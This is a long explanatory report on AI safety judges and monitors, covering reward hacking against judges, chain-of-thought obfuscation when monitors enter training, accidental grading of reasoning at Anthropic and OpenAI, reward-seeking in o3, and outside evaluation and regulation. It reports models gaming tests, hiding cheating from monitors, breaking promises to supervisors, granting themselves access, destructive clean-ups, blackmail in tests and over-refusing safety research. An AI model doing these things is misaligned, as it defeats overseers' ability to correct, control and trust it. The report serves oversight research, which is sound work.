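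The 70% monitor is the better test. By the same arithmetic, a cheat earned 1.4 against it and an honest attempt earned 0.65. Against the real language-model judge, with its initial error rates, both would have earned about 1.5. If only initial error rates mattered, the real judge should have done better than the 70% monitor, but it didn't. This is good evidence that it matters whether a judge's errors can be learned, separately from how many there are.

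### Making a monitor harder to exploit

Light or infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating. Heavy penalties suppressed it better but also trained the model more strongly to satisfy the monitor. When the penalty was doubled and made proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that avoided the penalty.

A developer can also drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. When probes flagged the answers, this stopped the model from changing its internal activity to avoid detection, but it didn't always prevent cheating. Even when a perfect monitor removed every successful cheat, four of ten runs ended in cheating. Training still included failed attempts to cheat and correct solutions that also replaced the tests, and these sustained the cheating.

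The model was also less likely to learn to cheat on easier problems. Without a monitor, it did so in 60% of runs, compared with all ten runs on the standard problems. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that models exploited their judges only on hard problems. When honest attempts nearly always fail, a cheat that gets accepted may be the only answer to a problem that earns a reward, and training then reinforces it strongly.

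Wong and colleagues tested their remedies on a medical task in which the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. A probe caught 18% of these answers at its first threshold and had no effect. At a lower threshold, it caught 75% but also flagged 48% of acceptable answers. Its accuracy was almost the same at both thresholds (62% and 61%). With the lower threshold, easier questions and flagged answers dropped from training, the rate of mistaken agreement fell by 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Medical performance fell by about 1 point.

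So many false alarms would be unacceptable in a reviewer that blocks users' work, while in training they keep some good answers from counting. A threshold that suits a deployed judge can therefore be a poor choice when the same judge is used as a training signal.

The remedies were less reliable in the third task, writing short biographies, where the model could raise its score by inventing detail. An improved language-model judge cut the rate of this behaviour by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. Even with the improved judge, Wikipedia supported only 32% of the model's factual claims, compared with 49% when the task had no loophole. Wong and colleagues caution that better monitoring does not replace designing the task well. They studied only one small model and loopholes they already knew about.

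### Choosing a judge to use as a reward

A developer who picks the judge with the best test score may pick the wrong one. In the coding task, the judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were 85.2% and 85.7% accurate before training. The model trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of new problems honestly, and the one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Wang also found that larger judges within a family were harder to fool, though the best still accepted about half of all wrong answers by the end of training. A developer learns more from a short trial run with each candidate, followed by a check of the outputs it passed, than from another test on a fixed set of examples.

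Lyu and colleagues propose starting with a check that takes fewer resources. The developer samples the task model's outputs, counts how often each known kind of bad output occurs, and measures how often the judge accepts it. For the coding agent, this would mean testing the judge on renamings as well as deletions and recording how often the agent tries each. In three of four runs where the researchers blocked one kind of bad output with a fixed rule, the check correctly predicted which kind would spread next. Fixing one of the judge's errors may therefore only redirect training to another. The check covers only the kinds of bad output that someone thought to include, and the first kind to spread is not always the one that dominates at the end.

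Lee and colleagues' results support using the judge's probability, if it can supply one, instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Their results and those for Qwen3Guard also support rewarding helpfulness separately, so that refusing everything isn't the easiest way to score well. If the finished product will include a filter, the developer should test the trained model with the filter off as well as on.

A second automated judge is useful for measuring the result, but its verdicts also need checking. In the coding task, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% as the model learned to get past it. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, so a developer who relied on them would still underestimate the cheating. *DACE* (2026) keeps its auditing classifier out of the reward so that the model cannot learn to exploit it directly, but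 the classifier may still share errors with the judge used in training. For the coding agent, someone would still have to sample the actions that every judge passed and ask the branch owners whether anything is missing.

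## Keeping a safety measure out of training

A *held-out judge* is one that a developer uses to measure the task model but never to train it. The argument for having one is that developers need at least one measure they can trust, and training against a measure weakens it as evidence of safety, so at least one measure should never contribute to the reward.

Training an agent against a safety monitor weakens the evidence the monitor provides. Suppose a coding agent either never cheats or cheats on one task in ten, and the developer thinks both equally likely. A monitor that catches 95% of cheating and raises no false alarms checks 100 tasks and flags nothing. An agent that cheats would get a clean record only about once in 20,000 tries, so this agent almost certainly never cheats. Now suppose the developer has trained the agent against the monitor, and as a result the monitor catches only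 1% of cheating. An agent that cheats would then get a clean record 90% of the time, so the developer would learn almost nothing from the same result.

Training a model on a safety judge's scores can make the model safer while making the judge less informative, as happened in some of the experiments with guard models. This premise therefore doesn't imply that such training always backfires.

The second premise fails where developers can check outcomes directly, for instance by asking every branch owner whether anything is missing. This is rarely practical, so developers usually need a judge. But keeping a judge out of training does not correct the errors it already has, including any it shares with the judge used in training.

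The argument also leaves open which measure to keep out of training. The main candidate for language models is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

### What a monitor gains from reading the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a test during the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model earned rewards for making software pass its tests, and it found two ways to cheat on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the tests count as skipped. The researchers could reliably count both afterwards with a simple text search.

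Researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitor an agent for cheating. One version of the monitor read only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also read its reasoning.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

A few altered lines can look like ordinary code, but the agent often stated its plan outright in its reasoning. In one case it noted that a real solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" a function the tests relied on.

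The 95% figure covers two crude, widespread tricks, one of which the researchers detected as early as the monitor did. The monitor also found rarer cheats, such as recovering the reference solution from files left undeleted by mistake. Nobody knows how much cheating left no trace in the reasoning.

### When the monitor's verdict entered the reward

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the agent's edited tests but failed the original ones. The monitor in this experiment read only the agent's reasoning.

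With ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more, and by the halfway point the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. In a second run, the agent earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it because the agent's reasoning read like normal debugging. Without their separate count of cheating, the researchers would have thought this agent was honest.

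This is an early result, and the cheating was simple. The agent could hide it only because the monitor did not check actions, and a reviewer that read the edits might have noticed the altered test. Complex cheating may also be hard to carry out without reasoning about it openly, though Baker and colleagues expect this to become easier as models improve.

The experiment also compared training against the monitor with using it as a filter, which rejected flagged solutions and let the agent try again, up to 32 attempts in total. Early on, the agent trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the ordinary agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the ordinary agent's rate stayed low. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the ordinary agent's attempts,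 but developers can see this kind of failure.

A developer could in principle train against the monitor and stop before the model starts hiding its misbehaviour. To do so, the developer would need a reliable count of actual misbehaviour, which these researchers had only because they designed the tasks to provide one. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against strong training pressure on the reasoning of advanced models.

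### Later tests of readable reasoning

To rely on a model's reasoning, developers need to know whether it stays informative. Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations of this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some add a hint to a question and test whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, or impossible programming tasks, where any passing solution must have cheated.

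The score is the share of true cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 95% scores 0.86, and random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that read only the reasoning scored well above those that read only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

Guan and colleagues also tracked the score during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. It rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable dip midway through one run. This suggests that the damage in the 2025 experiment came from penalising the reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning itself, though two runs are too few to confirm it.

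The researchers deliberately caused damage to check that the evaluations could detect it. When they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, the score dropped sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less. When they penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a small decline, possibly because the topics seldom came up in training. It is reassuring that the effect of this narrow pressure did not spread to all reasoning, but a developer with fewer evaluations could easily have missed the decline.

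Another warning sign would be models getting better at shaping their reasoning on request. Korbak, Carroll and colleagues think this ability is currently too weak to be a major risk, but caution that training directly on the reasoning could still make it less informative. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between this ability and monitorability varied with the task and the evaluation, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

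### Reasoning that reached the graders by accident

A policy of keeping reasoning out of the reward works only if the training software implements it correctly. Anthropic (2025) said in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards read the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred only in tasks involving computer interfaces and office work, and in a small set of science and engineering tasks.

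Reward code that can read a model's reasoning may not use it. A program that only runs software tests would ignore the reasoning, but a language model grading an answer might lower the score because of what the reasoning contains. The exposed reasoning did reach language-model graders in some cases. Anthropic does not know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That is still low, and Anthropic does not attribute the rise to the error that exposed the reasoning, though it considers some effect on such abilities plausible.

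The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An earlier, separate error had exposed reasoning in far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. Redwood estimates that checking 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them only about once in 4,000 tries. A sample of that size would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

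Redwood also acknowledged that Anthropic had reported the problem openly and that its case for the model's safety relied little on readable reasoning. Redwood did not consider the incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, and it thought the practical harm was small so far because the affected models were not very dangerous.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning out of its training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the reasoning during part of several recent models' training. It found the problem by building a system to detect such exposure and scanning past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

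OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected. Redwood Research mostly agreed and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

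The remaining concern is rare admissions of harmful goals. Suppose a model mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 episodes in every million, too few to move the average scores, but in a very large training run it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood put the chance of something like this at about 3%. The model would probably still reveal harmful actions in its reasoning as they happened, but developers would have lost an early sign of the goal behind them. OpenAI's further experiments found no substantial change in the properties they measured, even though nearly all of them exposed more samples than any of the released models had. However, those properties did not include rare admissions, and the experiment with three penalised topics shows that narrow pressure can have little effect on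 a broad set of evaluations.

### Developers who act on what they learn

A held-out judge can influence training even when the technical barrier between them is perfect. The judge is useful only if somebody acts on its findings, and that often means changing the training.

Fixing only the loopholes that a monitor flags can train an agent toward cheating that the monitor misses. Suppose an agent discovers 20 loopholes in its training tasks, and 19 of them are visible in its reasoning. If the developers close those 19, training continues to reward the last one while the monitor reports no cheating at all. Baker and colleagues raised this problem about their own work, since OpenAI had used the monitor's flags to decide which bugs to fix. They considered the pressure very small and had found no evidence of an effect.

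One reply is that closing a loophole differs from penalising the agent for mentioning it. Once the loophole is closed, cheating earns no reward, so the agent gains nothing by keeping quiet about it. Developers' decisions also exert much weaker pressure than a reward does, because they are comparatively few, while a reward acts on every training episode.

Anthropic tries to limit how much its safety measures leak into training by separating three sets of data. It keeps its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment as the final test. When the audits or monitoring reveal a problem, developers build a simple evaluation that recreates it and use that to compare possible fixes. They take the training data for the fix from a third source, unlike either of the others. For example, a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to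 stylistic features that were unevenly distributed in its training data. It corrected the imbalance without training on any requests of that kind, so they remained a fair test of the fix.

Keeping a safety measure out of training takes time. Anthropic spent several months on a fix for models that resorted to blackmail in tests, and has left some other problems alone because it does not yet understand their causes well enough. Developers also have to limit how often they adjust the training in response to the final test. If they keep adjusting it until the test finds no problems, they have selected by hand for a model that passes. Anthropic acknowledges that frequent changes of this kind could have an effect similar to training on the evaluation.

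### Penalties on answers that alter the reasoning

Grading a model's answers can change its reasoning, even if the grader never sees that reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments with the small model Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. In some runs, the word disappeared from the reasoning as well.

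In a harder test, the researchers made a puzzle impossible to solve honestly, so the model could succeed only by reading the stored solution or altering the program that checked it. A judge model, which never saw the reasoning or the commands, penalised explanations that mentioned reading the checking program. As training went on, the model mentioned reading the program less often in both its explanations and its reasoning, although it kept reading it.

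The research note proposes two causes. First, the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so habits learned for one can carry over to the other. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning, so reasoning that avoids a topic makes an acceptable answer more likely, and training reinforces both.

If the same thing happens in large models, training on a guard model's scores could make the reasoning less informative even when the guard reads only the answers. Redwood suspects that something similar matters more than the accidents. It guesses that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude models don't strongly distinguish reasoning from answers and sometimes reason in the answer, where training can penalise that reasoning.

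The experiments are weak evidence about large models. Readers of the note pointed out that a small model may barely distinguish its reasoning from its answer, that the cheat needed little thought, and that only cheating could earn the task reward. The judge's penalty also lowered the success rate from 93.8% to 82.6%, although a longer run recovered some of the loss.

A possible remedy is to use one model for the reasoning and another for the answer, so that habits learned for answers don't carry over to the reasoning. This sometimes preserved the penalised word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs, perhaps because the penalty on answers still affected the training of both models. The note also proposes changing the training rule so that this penalty no longer affects the model that writes the reasoning. Using two models would take more computation, up to twice as much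 without optimisation.

### Models that work out what a grader wants

A held-out judge could also mislead developers if the model behaves well only because it expects to be graded. This can happen even if none of the judge's verdicts leak into training. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever a grader scores highly, and a model may learn the general strategy of working out what that is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

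Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore created a conflict between the two. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

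The conflict matters because a model told only that graders prefer something might assume that users or developers prefer it too. Putting the beliefs into training documents instead of the prompt made the model less likely to dismiss them or recognise that it was being tested.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

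An honesty test could therefore rank the two versions in the wrong order. If both believed the grader wanted honesty, the late version would look safer, breaking 9% of its promises instead of 24%. Its good score would depend on a belief that might not hold in use.

The pattern also appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. In 14 programming evaluations of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version again followed the grader more on average than the early version did. Results for conflicts between other authorities changed much less. But the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users. The o3 results come from versions without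 safety training, so they do not show how often released models behave this way.

Reading the model's reasoning helps, because the late version often stated that it was choosing what the grader would reward. But models can also act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. A developer can change what the model believes about its grader, as this study did, and monitor real use, where the model may have less reason to expect a test.

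### When the harm cannot wait

Holding a detector out of training can let existing damage continue. If a coding agent deletes colleagues' work every day, a developer who refuses to train on any evidence of this will still measure the problem well, but won't use that evidence to fix it. The early gains in Baker and colleagues' experiment also show that penalties can help before the model starts learning to conceal its behavior.

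During early use inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have, carried out destructive clean-ups, or did far more than anyone had asked. Anthropic added training tasks that invite these behaviours and penalise them. In some tasks, the harmful action has already happened, and the model is trained to report it and avoid making things worse.

To protect its other measures, the company's developers built the tasks without repeatedly checking them against any evaluation, and made them unlike both the evaluations and the internal work where the problems had appeared. If the model later behaves better in that work, it has learned something more general than how to pass the new tasks. The tasks also give no reward for finishing a job, because such a reward could encourage the model to do the same harm less visibly.

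For the agent that deletes branches, a developer could do the same with invented projects in which software can check who owns each branch. The penalty would then depend on what the agent deleted, not on what it wrote about the deletion, so the monitor that reads its reasoning could stay out of training. But the rest of the agent's training would still reward finished tasks, so some incentive to hide the harm would remain.

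## Who builds, tunes and tests the judge

The developer who decides what to keep out of training usually makes the other decisions about the judge too. OpenAI trained the model behind Codex, wrote the policy for its action reviewer, built the reviewer, decided how much computation each review would use, and published the error rates. Anthropic did nearly all of this for Claude Code. The Safe RLHF researchers also controlled every step, from the definition of harm to the final count of harmful answers.

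Customers sometimes do part of this work themselves, such as writing the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard or setting Llama Guard's threshold and measuring what it misses. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI has published the code of its action reviewer, so outsiders can inspect it and try to fool it. But they can't check how it performs in everyday use because they lack OpenAI's records of real sessions.

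### The incentive to block less

Customers complain about false alarms at once and may switch to a rival product, but few complain about misses. A colleague whose branch has disappeared may never connect the loss to the agent, and may not be a customer of the company that sells it.

OpenAI continuously tracks how often its reviewer rejects actions, how much delay it adds and how often users override it, so a rise in false alarms appears in the daily figures. To measure misses, OpenAI relies on synthetic cases and staged attacks, so a rise in misses appears only when somebody runs another test that includes the kind of harm being missed.

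Suppose a stricter setting would stop 10 more dangerous actions in every 100,000 but block 8,000 more harmless ones, roughly the difference between auto mode's quick first stage and its full review. If one missed dangerous action does as much damage as 1,000 false alarms, the stricter setting is better, because it prevents damage equal to 10,000 false alarms and adds only 8,000. But if the company learns of only one miss in ten, it will count the damage prevented as equal to only 1,000 false alarms, and could choose the laxer setting in good faith.

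Computation costs money too. OpenAI released its reviewer in April 2026 using GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, although more powerful models had recognised risks better in its own tests. In August, Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the classifier's work. Those subscribers now have one less reason to avoid it, but Anthropic pays for any extra checking.

Companies also have reasons to be strict. A publicised disaster could harm a company far more than many small annoyances, at least if somebody can trace the harm to the agent. Some leniency does make users safer, though, because people switch off safeguards that interrupt them too often. According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of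 interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users were avoiding manual approval, but frequent mistaken blocks could also lead people to switch off safeguards.

A company that makes its judge more lenient may therefore be protecting users, its sales, or both. An outsider needs the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate at several settings to assess this choice, measured on cases the company did not select.

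### What a developer knows about its own agents

Developers have good reason to build and tune their own judges, because they have the records of what went wrong. At Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode stopped both agents. An outside firm might not have thought to test for either action.

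The developer can also change the judge as soon as it finds a weakness, without negotiating access or waiting for a contract. The relevant records may contain customers' code or trade secrets, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors.

A developer could build the judge and choose its settings, but still let someone else measure its misses. How much that would help depends partly on who chooses and pays the tester.

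### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested this question on factory pollution audits. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to submit these audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of the plants. About half, picked at random, kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

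The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

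The trial changed at the same time how auditors were chosen, who paid them, how their work was checked and what bonuses they could earn, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. False readings in Gujarat were also easier to catch than a safety judge's wrong verdicts would be, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again, whereas two people may disagree about whether an agent's action was harmful. The regulator could punish a plant that broke the limit, and it had many auditors to choose from. Few organisations can test a leading AI company's monitors, and some of them take no fee.

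The trial is still a good reason to distrust a favourable score when a company chose its own tester and nobody repeated the measurements.

### Attacks that the developer never saw

Apollo Research's test of auto mode addressed part of this problem by keeping some attacks secret. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, with recommendations, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

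The miss rate across the combined shared and secret sets fell from 12% to 7%. The combined results include attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the secret set is better evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. If the old version also missed 12% of the secret set, the new one missed about 6% + 0.02 × 88%, or nearly 8%.

Anthropic did not report how the changes affected false alarms in this test. It says it mainly gave the classifier more information, which can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but a classifier that blocked more would also have missed fewer attacks. The 7% also does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than an agent's usual mistakes.

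The public error rates come from Anthropic. Apollo's account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), describes the types of test and the lessons but gives no miss rates. Apollo sells a monitoring product, Watcher, and invites other developers to have their monitors tested. Apollo could gain from exposing flaws in another company's monitor, but also from keeping that company as a partner.

A test is harder to keep secret when it has to run on the developer's own computers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an evaluator tested a Google model without Google being able to read the prompts. Hiding the prompts would keep Google from tuning its models or filters to the test, even by accident.

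### A comparison paid for by one competitor

Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. The test used 72 scenarios, each run ten times, in which a web page or other outside material contained hostile instructions. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent | No reviewer | With the company's reviewer |
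|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presents the result as evidence that auto mode reduces the risk from such attacks, but the test shows that the Claude models resisted them well and provides little evidence about the judge. At a success rate of 0.09% without a reviewer, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. OpenAI's reviewer faced many more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The success rate was about 70% lower with it, although Codex's sandbox, which the other setting removes, may account for part of the difference.

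The test also left out the safeguards built into each company's own browser tools. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before the results were published, and that testing this version could change the results. Even if a test is fair, it can give a selective picture because the company that commissions it can decide which products to include and whether to publish the results.

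### Assessors inside the companies

Outside tests of a finished product can't show how a company monitors its internal agents or what happens during training. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that working inside a company allows deeper assessments under stronger security controls. It recommends that evaluators work continuously and examine areas including the monitoring of internal agents, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns.

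METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has more freedom under its arrangement with Anthropic than it had in some earlier work. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

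METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the next month, shows how much redactions can remove. It examines how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, not a safety judge. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that important evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

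Redactions are not always so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal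 tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in detail, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's two arrangements.

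| Assessor | What it can see | Limits on what it can publish | What it can refuse or reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | The model with and without guardrails, and its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text | It revealed the approval requirement |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Nearly what an employee can | Anthropic can redact non-public information | It can publish without Anthropic's consent and reveal that redactions affected its findings |
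| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and must confirm facts that come only from staff | It can refuse redactions requested only because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, inside OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | It keeps editorial control and can reveal which requests for access OpenAI declined |

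The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because those may be the models that most need outside scrutiny. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management will read them.

In an earlier exercise, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research spent three weeks in July and August 2026 testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. With this access, they found gaps in the monitoring, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Their full 61-page report went only to OpenAI.

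In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) stated that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was already changing its monitoring while Rein and Kaufman worked, so it is unclear how much of the wider coverage resulted from their test. Outsiders could not have told from the finished products which training runs the company monitored.

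### Whether an invited assessor is independent

Critics object that a company can choose assessors who are unlikely to cause trouble, or end the arrangement if they do. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

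OpenAI's programme has drawn a different complaint, about access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised outside researchers access comparable to an employee's. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz calls the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but thinks OpenAI has not kept the promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

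METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and the computation to run them. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either. Both publish the conditions under which they work, and Apollo insisted on being able to explain the limits of its work in public.

They have also published unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise it. This criticism is better evidence of independence than a policy on fees, because METR needed Anthropic's cooperation.

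An unpaid assessor can still depend on a company for access. An organisation that studies unreleased models can't continue without it, so it has something to lose by angering their developers. Readers of published criticism also can't tell which questions an assessor decided not to ask. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, officially to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant further access. Even an honest assessor must often trust what the company provides. Redwood Research, which reviewed an OpenAI draft before publication, noted that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

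Independence also achieves little if the company can ignore the findings. Apollo, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may accomplish little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Under the arrangements above, an assessor who finds that a judge misses 20% of dangerous actions can report the figure, subject to redaction, but the company still decides whether to change the threshold.

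### What law and codes require

A legal requirement could prevent a company from ending outside scrutiny when it becomes inconvenient. So far, the rules leave much of the choice to developers and focus on extreme risks.

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models agree to test the models for severe risks and to have independent external evaluators test them too. They can skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. They must always consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These categories probably don't cover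 a reviewer that lets a coding agent delete a colleague's branch.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so most failures of an everyday safety judge would not count.

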